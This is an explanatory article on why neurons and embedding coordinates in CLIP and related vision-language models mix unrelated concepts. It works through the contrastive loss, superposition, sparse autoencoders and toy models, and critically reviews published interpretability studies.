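# Why vision-language models bind unrelated concepts into single units

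## How CLIP works, and what it means for a unit to respond to unrelated concepts

A vision-language model is a neural network, or a set of networks, that handles images and text together. CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is one of the best known. OpenAI released it in January 2021, and other groups have since built the part that processes images into larger systems such as LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about pictures. CLIP scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. To classify a photograph as a ship or a car, it scores the photograph against the captions "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of a car", and the caption with the higher score gives the classification.

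Many of the numbers that CLIP computes on the way to that score are hard to label. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* describes neurons that each correspond to several concepts, often unrelated ones, such as ships and cars. This makes it harder to trace a model's output back through its parts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Zoom In*, an essay on studying networks neuron by neuron. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them represents 25 connections, one for each pair of meanings.

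Researchers noticed mixed neurons in image classifiers before CLIP existed. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, credit two papers from 2016 and 2017 as perhaps the first to identify them explicitly. The best-known example, in the classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) lists others, including a unit for mountains and highways and a unit for dining rooms and fire escapes. Neuroscientists call the same thing in brains "mixed selectivity". InceptionV1 learned from category labels and had no text encoder, so mixing doesn't require training on captions, though such training may still account for some of the mixing in CLIP.

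### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. OpenAI trained versions with two kinds of image encoder. One is a ResNet, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the picture. The other is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches (14 by 14 pixels in the version called ViT-L/14) and passes information between them. The text encoder is also a transformer. Each encoder ends in a linear map (a matrix multiplication) that brings its output to a common length, which is 512 numbers in the smaller ViT-B/32 and 768 in ViT-L/14. Image and text vectors are therefore in the same space, and their directions can be compared directly.

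CLIP compares the two vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which does not depend on their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

OpenAI trained both encoders together on 400 million image-caption pairs, in batches of 32,768, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. A batch of three is enough to show how the training loss works. Suppose it holds a photo and a caption of a ship, of a car and of a dog. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of photo $i$ and caption $j$. There are nine such numbers; three belong to true pairs and six to mismatched ones. The loss for the ship photo is

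$$\ell_1 = -\log \frac{e^{s_{11}/\tau}}{e^{s_{11}/\tau} + e^{s_{12}/\tau} + e^{s_{13}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that training adjusts along with the weights. A smaller $\tau$ magnifies small differences in similarity. The fraction works like a probability that the ship photo goes with the ship caption.

Suppose the ship photo has similarity 0.3 with its own caption, 0.2 with the car caption and 0.0 with the dog caption, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The fraction is then 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. If training lowers the photo's similarity with the car caption to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. The dog caption adds little to the loss because its similarity with the photo is already low.

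The full loss averages six terms of this kind, since each photo must pick out its caption and each caption must pick out its photo:

$$L = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} \;-\; \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

In a real batch, each photo is compared with 32,767 wrong captions. The formula depends only on the temperature and the angles between vectors. It has no list of concepts and no term for any single coordinate of a vector.

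### Neurons, embedding coordinates and preferred axes

A "unit" is any single number inside a model that a researcher can read on its own. The two kinds that matter most in CLIP are in different parts of the model.

Neurons are inside the encoders. Each block of a transformer contains a small sub-network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which maps its input to a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and maps the result back to a shorter list. A neuron is one entry of the longer list after the nonlinear function is applied. In a ResNet, the equivalent is one channel of a convolutional layer. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, counted 352,256 neurons in a mid-sized LLaVA, with 11,008 in each of 32 blocks. An embedding coordinate is one entry of the final vector in the shared space, so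 CLIP has only several hundred of them.

The nonlinear function gives neurons preferred axes. ReLU, the simplest such function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the rotation changes what the network computes, and the original axes matter to the computation. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of language models, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) argue from this that individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own. This is only a tendency, and the cat-and-car neuron is an exception.

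Embedding coordinates come from a linear map with no activation function after it. Applying the same rotation to every image and text vector preserves the angles between them, and therefore the loss. The training objective thus gives no reason for "ship" to lie along coordinate 212 rather than spread over all 512, although quirks of the optimization procedure could still favor some axes. One should therefore expect an embedding coordinate to mix unrelated concepts by default, but a neuron that does so needs more explanation.

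### When are two concepts unrelated?

Units that respond to different-looking inputs can be multi-faceted or polysemantic. A multi-faceted unit responds to inputs that share a meaning. A well-known example published by OpenAI is CLIP's "Spider-Man" neuron, which responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a yellow neuron that responds to the color and also to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". A polysemantic unit responds to several concepts with no shared meaning, such as cat faces and car fronts. Usage varies, and the glossary in *Zoom In* treats polysemantic neurons as a special case of "multifaceted" ones. Separating the two is more useful here because only polysemantic units are puzzling, whereas a model that learns to connect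 a picture of a spider with its name is doing what it was trained to do.

Whether a neuron responds to one concept or several is partly a human judgement. A neuron that responds to airplanes and airports could count as having one concept or two, while the case for two would be much stronger if it responded to donuts and carrots. Gurnee and colleagues define a monosemantic neuron as one that activates for exactly one feature, but concede that this depends on what counts as a single feature rather than a combination of related ones. Even the stock CLIP example of ships and cars is open to argument, since both are vehicles.

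Automated scoring still depends on this judgement. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of CLIP, has a language model rate a list of concepts from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (one clear meaning). The instructions let the model infer an abstract theme from what the items share, so a model that applies them loosely could group ships and cars as "transport" and give them a high rating. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter test. One model writes an explanation of a unit from some examples, and a second model uses it to predict the unit's behavior on new examples. The score is how much better those predictions are than an uninformed guess. However, the researcher still chooses how specific the explanation should be, and a unit can pass at one level of detail and fail at another.

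A unit may also track one thing for which people have no ready word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and adds that it need not have a natural human description. *Zoom In* describes neurons in InceptionV1 that at first made no sense to Olah and colleagues. They turned out to respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Someone who sorted the images by the objects in them could easily have called those neurons polysemantic.

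Despite this worry, some neurons clearly respond to unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues studied the cat-and-car neuron using feature visualization, a method that adjusts an image step by step to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property in common. The worry applies more strongly to counts, because any figure for the share of a model's neurons that are polysemantic depends on how the person or program doing the labeling separated related concepts from unrelated ones.

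*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the disagreement comes from conflating several standards. A unit might have a "single meaning" because the inputs that activate it are coherent, because it has a short description, or because it plays one causal role in the model's computation, and a unit can meet some of these standards and fail others. The paper treats two requirements as essential. The unit must correspond to a single variable that has a causal effect inside the model, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Researchers usually find mixed units by looking at the images that most activate a neuron, but this gives only indirect evidence of whether the unit meets either requirement.

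### Features and superposition

Explaining why concepts get mixed requires some account of how a model stores them in the first place. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "contains a ship". The usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, so that the activation vector is a weighted sum:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

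Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present and $w_i$ is its direction, which can lie along a single neuron's axis or involve many neurons. The assumption has held up well enough to be useful, but it is incomplete. Black and colleagues multiplied all the activations in one layer of an image classifier by a constant and found that this could change the meaning of the later layers' output, even though it left the direction of the activations unchanged.

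If the directions have length 1, the simplest way to read feature $i$ is to take the inner product of $h$ with $w_i$. The result is $f_i$ plus interference, which is the total contribution from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to $w_i$.

The short definition of superposition is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition with two conditions. First, the feature directions must overlap, meaning that each has a nonzero inner product with at least one other. Second, the features must be recoverable, meaning that a single function, called a decoder, can recover every feature value from the activation vector to within a stated tolerance. The short definition guarantees some overlap, because a space of 512 dimensions has room for only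 512 mutually perpendicular directions. The second condition rules out cases where the features have collapsed together and the information is lost.

Two features in one dimension can satisfy both conditions. Suppose a single number goes up by 1 when an image contains a ship and down by 1 when it contains a car. The two directions are exact opposites, so they overlap completely. Yet a decoder that reads positive values as "ship" and negative values as "car" fails only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens in one image in 10,000 if each appears independently in 1 percent of images. This decoder accounts for about 99 percent of the variance in each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for half, however rare the features are, so whether features count as recoverable depends on the kind of decoder allowed.

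Superposition with more features than dimensions forces some units to be polysemantic, but a polysemantic unit does not prove that the model has more features than dimensions. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates and two features, with "ship" along (0.71, 0.71) and "car" along (0.71, −0.71). The first coordinate rises equally for ships and cars, so it looks polysemantic when read alone. Yet the inner product of the two directions is zero, so the features do not overlap, and a 45-degree rotation puts each on its own coordinate without losing information. Shi and colleagues use the same rotation to argue that polysemantic responses depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas overlap between features does not.

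### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations to try to separate the concepts mixed together in single units. The encoder multiplies the activation vector $h$ by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which gives $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent. Most latents are zero for any given input, so $z$ is a sparse code. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector as $\hat{h} = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n + b_d$, where $d_i$ is the direction for latent $i$ and $b_d$ is a constant vector. Together, the directions are called the dictionary. Ideally, if a neuron responds to both ships and cars, the SAE has one latent that is active for ships and another that is active for cars.

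Training needs no labels. It adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ while limiting the number of active latents, either by penalizing the size of $z$ or by keeping only its few largest entries. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of dimensions in the layer, so 6,144 latents for a layer of 768 dimensions give an expansion factor of 8. It is usually well above 1 because a layer that holds more features than dimensions needs a dictionary with more directions than dimensions. A low reconstruction error shows that the dictionary can rebuild the activations, but not that the model itself uses the dictionary's directions. Shi and colleagues treat these as separate claims that need separate evidence.

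### Four explanations

Researchers have four main explanations for why units in CLIP mix concepts, and more than one may be true. The first is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. The second is that the training data often pairs certain concepts in images and captions, and these end up on the same unit. The third is that the contrastive loss depends on the angles between embeddings, not on how they line up with the axes, so nothing in it gives a concept its own coordinate. The fourth is accident, since random initialization and the course of training can leave two concepts on one unit even when there was room to keep them apart.

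## What has been found inside CLIP and its relatives

Two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI published a study of CLIP's neurons. Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four versions of the model. For each neuron, they generated images by feature visualization, found the dataset pictures that activated it most, and tested which English words, shown as images, activated it most. Most neurons had one theme, such as a region of the world, a famous person, an emotion or a style of art.

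The researchers also classified a sample of 50 neurons by hand, which gives a rough idea of how common mixing is. They found 38 (76 percent) interpretable and nine (18 percent) polysemantic, though each separate meaning was clear. They could not make sense of the other three (6 percent). The sample is small, so the true share of polysemantic neurons could plausibly be from 7 to 29 percent.

Polysemantic neurons in CLIP often combined concepts through what Goh and colleagues call "suspicious links". One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. These concepts have little in common besides letters in their names, and CLIP responds to printed words as well as objects. The links may have formed early in training, when the model could not yet distinguish the words, or they may be an efficient way to pack concepts together. Goh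 and colleagues say the links could also be coincidences, since any two concepts have many aspects that might overlap.

CLIP can recognize a concept that has no neuron of its own. It represents most of the people it can recognize with combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each. OpenAI staff noticed that CLIP could often tell when a personal photo came from San Francisco, but they never found a San Francisco neuron.

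### What the most activating images leave out

The labels for these neurons come largely from the images that activate them most, so they can miss what causes weaker responses. Goh and colleagues labeled more than 400 images that activated an "East Africa" neuron to different degrees, without knowing how strongly each image activated it. The strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium responses, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Another neuron responds most strongly to jails but also plays a weaker role in representing the emotion "persecuted".

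Top images can also make a direction look meaningful when it has no special role in the model. Suppose a layer represents images as points in a plane, with ships near (3, 1), cars near (1, 3) and dogs near (−2, 2). If we rank the images by their inner product with a random direction, such as (0.8, 0.6), ships score about 3.0, cars about 2.6 and dogs about −0.4. If each group is tightly clustered, the top ten will all be ships, and the direction will look like a ship detector. If the groups are more spread out, the top ten will mix ships and cars, and the direction will look polysemantic.

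The top images in this example look coherent only because similar images lie close together, which puts them at the same end of most directions. Real layers have many more dimensions and groups, but the same thing can happen in any layer that places similar images together. A study of top images therefore needs a comparison with random directions. Goh and colleagues write that neurons were easier to interpret than random directions, which suggests that the themes they found are real, but this was a general impression and they give no figures for it.

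### Following a neuron to the output

Another approach is to measure what a neuron contributes to CLIP's output. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt did this for vision transformers, mainly the 12-layer ViT-B/32. A vision transformer keeps a vector for each patch of the picture and one for an extra position, the class token. Each layer adds to these vectors, and a linear map turns the final class-token vector into the image embedding.

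A neuron can add directly to the class token's vector, but this direct effect is almost the same for every image and so reveals little. Researchers can also replace the neuron's activation with its average and rerun the rest of the network, which measures what the study calls the indirect effect. The trouble is that later layers often make up for the change, partly because many neurons encode the same concept. The study therefore isolates one route, from the neuron into the patch vectors, through the attention heads of later layers, and straight to the output. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions. For neuron $n$ and image $I$, this "second-order effect" is

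$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l',\,h,\,i} \underbrace{p_i(I)\; a_i^{l',h}(I)}_{\text{depends on the image}} \; \underbrace{P\,W^{l',h}\,w_n}_{\text{fixed}}$$

where $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ and $w_n$ is the vector it adds there when active. The number $a_i^{l',h}$ is how much the class token attends to position $i$ in head $h$ of a later layer $l'$, the matrix $W^{l',h}$ is what that head applies to the information it copies, and $P$ is the final linear map. The sum is a vector in the shared space, so researchers can compare it with text.

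Through any single attention head, the neuron can only push the embedding along one fixed line. This line differs between heads, so a neuron could in principle push the embedding one way for ships and another way for cars. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

Gandelsman and colleagues measured the effects by replacing them with their averages over about 5,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and checking how well CLIP still classified ImageNet. Replacing the effects of every neuron in a layer at once reduced accuracy most in layers 8 to 10. In layer 9, accuracy fell to 29.6 percent. When they averaged out the indirect effects instead, it fell only to 52.3 percent, because later layers compensated.

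Each neuron mattered for only a small share of images. When the researchers kept a neuron's own effect only where it was large, on fewer than 2 percent of images, and used its average effect everywhere else, accuracy barely changed. But 2 percent of ImageNet is enough images to fill 20 categories, so a neuron can be unimportant for nearly every image and still respond to several unrelated things.

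The researchers then found the direction along which each neuron's effects varied most, known as the first principal component. In layer 9, it accounted for 48.2 percent of the variance in the second-order effects, compared with 11.0 percent for the indirect effects. Although this left out more than half of the variance in the second-order effects, keeping only the variation along each neuron's direction barely changed ImageNet accuracy, so one direction per neuron is a good approximation for that task. Results were similar for the larger ViT-L/14.

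If a neuron responds to both ships and cars but can push the embedding in only one direction, it moves a picture of a ship toward text about cars too, unless other neurons correct for it. Gandelsman and colleagues built images from a neuron's unrelated concepts, and these images misled CLIP's classifier, which shows that the mixing affects the model's behavior.

To put a neuron's direction $r$ into words, the researchers approximated it as a weighted sum of text embeddings:

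$$r \approx \gamma_1 t_1 + \gamma_2 t_2 + \dots + \gamma_m t_m$$

The algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, first picks the text whose embedding lines up best with $r$. It then picks the text that lines up best with the unexplained part of $r$, refits all the weights, and repeats until it has $m$ texts. The candidates were either 10,000 or 30,000 common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions from ChatGPT. With 128 texts per neuron, CLIP came close to its original accuracy.

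Here are the leading texts for four neurons in layer 9, leaving out those with negative weights:

| Neuron | Image descriptions | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | falling snowflakes; a person in extreme weather; a holiday service | snowy, frost, closings, advent |
| 391 | a wooden sled; a wooden cutting board; beach accessories | woodworking, cedar, heirloom |
| 2137 | a lime garnish; candies in glass containers; a melting popsicle | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan |
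| 2914 | a stretch limousine; a pinstriped suit; a caricature of a celebrity; a bullmastiff's neck folds | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |

Neuron 2914 is the study's main example of mixing. Its words include "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car, and the images it affects most show boats and cars.

### Does a list of texts build in the finding?

The algorithm returns as many texts as the researcher asks for, so even a neuron with a single concept would get a long list. By a rough calculation, if the 30,000 words had embeddings pointing in random directions in ViT-B/32's 512-dimensional space, the best match for any target vector would capture about 3 percent of its squared length. After 128 rounds of picking the best match for the remainder, the list would capture about 99 percent, even if the target were random. Real text embeddings are not random, so the true figure would differ,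 but rebuilding a direction from 128 texts does not show that it contains more than one concept.

A list whose leading texts are clearly unrelated would be better evidence. Most of the neurons in the table are less mixed than they first appear. Neuron 4 seems to be about winter, since snow causes closings and Advent falls largely in December. Neuron 391 is mostly about wood, and neuron 2137 is mostly about sweets and drinks. Neuron 2914 might be about luxury, although the bullmastiff does not fit.

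A neuron's leading words can also suggest a mix of concepts that its top images do not show. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, applied a similar method to a ResNet version of CLIP. The top images for one neuron show routers, but its leading words are "kobe", "alfa" (with a negative weight) and "redmond". When they isolated this neuron's contribution through one attention head, the leading word was "routers". Someone who saw only the first list would probably have called the neuron polysemantic.

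One reason may be that a single direction describes these ResNet neurons less well. Using one direction per neuron lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7 to 66.9 percent, and using four lowered it to 70.0 percent. A neuron's contribution through one head of this network's final attention layer always lies along a fixed line, so accuracy stayed at 70.7 percent, as expected, with a separate direction for each neuron-head pair.

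Splitting neurons by head separated some of their concepts. For example, a butterfly neuron had a narrower role in one head, where its top images showed clothing with butterflies on it. But Bu and Gandelsman found that many neuron-head pairs were still polysemantic. They also report that far more pairs than neurons have tightly clustered top images, but this comparison is weak because it uses raw counts and there are dozens of pairs for every neuron.

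The case for mixing is strongest where different kinds of evidence agree, as they do for the neuron with boats and cars. Gandelsman and colleagues make the broader claim that every neuron corresponds to several concepts. Lists of texts cannot establish that, and the study does not report what lists the algorithm returns for random directions.

### Counting concepts in the last layer

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) counted concepts using Broden, a dataset of 63,305 images that people had already labeled with 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, textures and colors. For each concept, they took equal numbers of images with and without it and ranked them by their position along a direction in CLIP's final embedding space. They counted the concept as encoded if the ranking had an average precision of at least 0.9, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random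 one scores about 0.5. This test uses the whole ranking, so it avoids the problem of looking only at top images.

The average number of concepts per direction ranged from 3 in OpenAI's ResNet-50 to 16 in a ViT-B/16 that another group had trained on LAION-2B, a public dataset of image-caption pairs. Most of the CLIP models averaged more than 10. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that these models are "highly polysemantic".

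That conclusion depends on which directions Crabbé and colleagues tested. They used the right singular vectors of a matrix whose rows are the embeddings of the captions CLIP uses to classify ImageNet, one per category. These vectors are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the captions line up with them, rather than embedding coordinates.

Singular vectors tend to combine similar categories. Suppose there are only two captions, for ships and cars, and their embeddings $a$ and $b$ have equal length and form an acute angle. The singular vectors then point along $a + b$ and $a - b$. Ships and cars score equally along the first, even though each category has its own direction. Some of the mixing may therefore come from the choice of directions, and the counts don't measure how many concepts a neuron or an embedding coordinate has.

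The count also doesn't show whether the concepts are unrelated. Crabbé and colleagues point out that Broden has no duplicate concepts, but distinct concepts can still be closely related. In both of OpenAI's smaller vision transformers, the concepts best encoded by the most important direction for classification were "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated", which all describe patterned surfaces. In the ResNet-101, they were "moon bounce", "inflatable bounce game" and "ball pit". Merging such concepts would lower the counts, and testing more than 1,197 concepts could raise them.

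### Is CLIP more mixed than an ordinary classifier?

Crabbé and colleagues also found that CLIP encoded more distinct concepts in total across its directions than classifiers trained on ImageNet's category labels. Some CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures also encoded many concepts, so a larger collection of pictures cannot be the whole explanation. However, a model could encode more concepts without mixing them, by spreading the extra ones over different directions.

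In *CoE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how much individual channels mix concepts in CLIP's ResNet-50 and in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. For each channel, they collected 15 relevant image patches, had GPT-4o describe each patch with three short terms, and merged terms with the same meaning. A channel scored as more polysemantic if its terms were more varied and more evenly spread. On average, CLIP's channels scored higher than the ImageNet model's.

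However, all the patches came from ImageNet. The classifier had trained on similar pictures, while CLIP had trained on a much broader collection. If a CLIP channel responds to comic-book art, which is rare in ImageNet, its 15 patches could be a miscellaneous set of weak matches that make the channel look mixed. Yu and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they also suggest that CLIP's channels really are more mixed because its training data covers more categories. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, although repeating it with pictures from each model's own training data would help.

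The score has other limits. A channel that responds only to sharks could produce the terms "shark", "water" and "blue", and each would count separately. Human judges agreed with the score on 75 percent of 300 pairs of channels, but they were told to compare how many concepts the patches shared, not how unrelated those concepts were. The score also depends on how the patches are chosen. When Yu and colleagues compared ResNets of different depths, deeper models looked more polysemantic if patches were chosen by their relevance to the model's prediction, but less polysemantic if patches were chosen by how strongly they activated the channel.

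### Neurons in a model that writes text

LLaVA feeds the output of CLIP's image encoder into a language model. Xu and colleagues studied the neurons in that language model, using 23,000 images with detailed descriptions. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded to every image patch and every piece of text. Some neurons responded almost entirely to images and others almost entirely to text.

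A third group responded to both, usually to the same concept in each. One neuron responded to donuts in a picture and to words about them in the description, which makes it multi-faceted by the definitions used here. Xu and colleagues report that other neurons tend toward polysemanticity. The language model learned mainly by predicting text, so CLIP's contrastive loss cannot be the direct cause of the mixing in its neurons.

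It is harder to say how common such mixing is. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize each neuron in one sentence. They then tried to predict the neuron's activations from that summary, using GPT-4o for text and a separate program for images. The average correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect prediction, was 0.16 for image neurons, 0.24 for text neurons and 0.235 for neurons that responded to both.

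Polysemantic neurons would produce low scores like these, because one sentence cannot easily cover several unrelated meanings. But the scores could also be low because the prediction method was crude. For images, the program outlined the objects that matched the summary and predicted full activation inside the outline and none outside it. A neuron with one clear meaning could score badly if it responded more to a dog's face than to its legs.

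### Do mixed units prove superposition?

Researchers often treat mixed units as a sign of superposition. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, for example, cites superposition and limits on representation as reasons why neurons respond to concepts that seem unrelated. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) go further in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, writing that their experiments on CLIP's ViT-L/14 prove that superposition is present.

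They made 500 simple images, each with one to five colored shapes. The images varied in 16 features: five shapes, six colors and five positions. For each unit, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each feature appeared. They then studied the units with the most uneven counts. One unit in the 16th block responded strongly to circles, squares, pink and red, but weakly to triangles and blue.

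This shows that a unit can respond to several labeled features, but not that the features are in superposition. The researchers recorded 1,024 units in each block, which is more than enough for all 16 features to have perpendicular directions. Even then, a unit can respond to several features if their directions do not line up with the units. CLIP must represent far more than these 16 features, so superposition may well be present in the same layers. Testing for it would require estimating the directions for "circle" and "square", measuring whether they overlap, and checking that both features can still be recovered.

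The choice of units makes mixing even less surprising. The researchers call them neurons, but they recorded the output of each MLP's final linear layer, which comes after the nonlinear function. Like embedding coordinates, these outputs have no activation function of their own to give them preferred axes.

The unit in the 16th block might also have a simpler explanation. Circles and squares fill more of the space around them than triangles do, and pink is close to red, so the unit could be responding to the amount of reddish area in the picture. Its four labels would then describe a single property. The researchers also picked their examples from 24,576 units, and in a group that large some will look selective by chance. A comparison with random directions would show how many such units to expect.

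Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also tested whether shared units explain why CLIP confuses which attribute belongs to which object. When CLIP compared a picture of a red square and a green circle with the text "a green square", a map of the regions that influenced its score highlighted both shapes. For each pair of features, they measured how strongly the 1,000 most selective units favored the two. Pairs that the units favored more strongly tended to have average image embeddings that were closer together, and a simple classifier based on those averages made more mistakes on those pairs.

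They describe this link as a weak correlation. It could arise simply because features that look alike would tend to activate the same units and have similar embeddings. The classifier also had to identify only one feature at a time, so its mistakes do not show whether CLIP matched the right color to the right shape.

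## The superposition account: more concepts than dimensions

The superposition account starts from the fact that pictures and captions on the open web involve far more concepts than any layer of CLIP has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that if features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, by the pigeonhole principle.

Two facts make the shortage of dimensions less severe. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Any one picture also contains only a few of the concepts a model might represent, so the small overlaps between directions usually cause little interference. On this view, a neuron that responds to ships and cars is one part of a code spread over many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggest that real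 networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks" in which each concept would have its own neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, links this idea to compressed sensing, the older mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero signal from a small number of measurements.

### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on networks whose features they had chosen themselves. The input is a list $f$ of $d$ feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

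$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction $w_i$ of feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of constants that training adjusts. Written out for one feature, the reconstruction is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big)$$

Training minimizes the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. Importance stands for how much getting the feature wrong would reduce performance on a real task.

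A network with two dimensions for five features of differing importance kept more of them when they were zero more often. When the features were almost always nonzero, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was zero 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

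In the pentagon, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates that if two neighbors are present at full strength, the inner product for the first is 1.31 instead of 1. Even when only one feature is present, each neighbor gets a false reading of 0.31. The two features on the far side get −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. A negative constant can also remove the false 0.31 if the network lengthens its direction vectors to compensate. With $\lVert w_i\rVert^2 = 1.45$ and $b_i = -0.45$, a single feature at full strength reads exactly 1 and all the others read 0, but a feature at half strength reads 0.28 instead of 0.5.

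### Why rare features can share

In the version without a ReLU, interference does damage even when only one feature is present, because that feature produces false readings on absent ones. Making all features rarer reduces this damage, but it reduces the benefit of representing a feature by the same proportion, so greater rarity never makes sharing dimensions worthwhile. The ReLU removes negative interference on absent features, so two features with opposite directions disturb each other only when both are present, which happens much less often.

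In the earlier example, one dimension goes up for ships and down for cars. If each appears independently in a fraction $p$ of images, a network that always reads cars as absent has an average squared error of $p$. A network that shares the dimension misreads both concepts whenever they appear together, for an error of $2p^2$. When $p$ is 1 percent, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. Sharing gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half.

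Importance matters too. Suppose errors about cars count $I$ times as much as errors about ships. Sharing now costs $(1+I)p^2$, dropping cars costs $Ip$ and dropping ships costs $p$, so sharing is the best of the three when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} < I < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Two concepts that each appear in 30 percent of images should share a dimension only if neither is more than about 2.3 times as important as the other. If each appears in 1 percent, the ratio can be as high as 99. Sparser concepts can therefore differ more in importance and still be worth putting in one dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the features' sparsity and relative importance. They found the same three outcomes (dropped, shared or given the whole dimension), with sharp boundaries between them.

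### Six concepts on four neurons

Opposite directions need negative numbers, and a neuron with a ReLU cannot go below zero. Such neurons can still share by using combinations. Suppose there are four neurons and six concepts, and each concept switches on a different pair:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Violin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
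| Pizza | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cactus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tractor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Owl | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to ships, violins and pizzas. The reading for a concept is the sum of its two neurons' activations, minus 1, passed through the ReLU. A picture of a ship gives activations of (1, 1, 0, 0), so the ship reading is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Violin, pizza, cactus and tractor each have one active neuron and read 0. Owl has none, and the ReLU turns its −1 into 0. All six readings are correct, although every neuron responds to three unrelated concepts.

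The code fails when a picture contains a ship and an owl. Their pairs have no neuron in common, so all four neurons light up and all six concepts read as present. No readout could identify the right two, because a violin with a tractor, or a pizza with a cactus, would produce exactly the same activations. The problem is rarer when concepts are sparse. If each concept appears independently in 1 percent of pictures, two or more appear together in about one picture in 700, compared with about a third of pictures if each appears in 20 percent.

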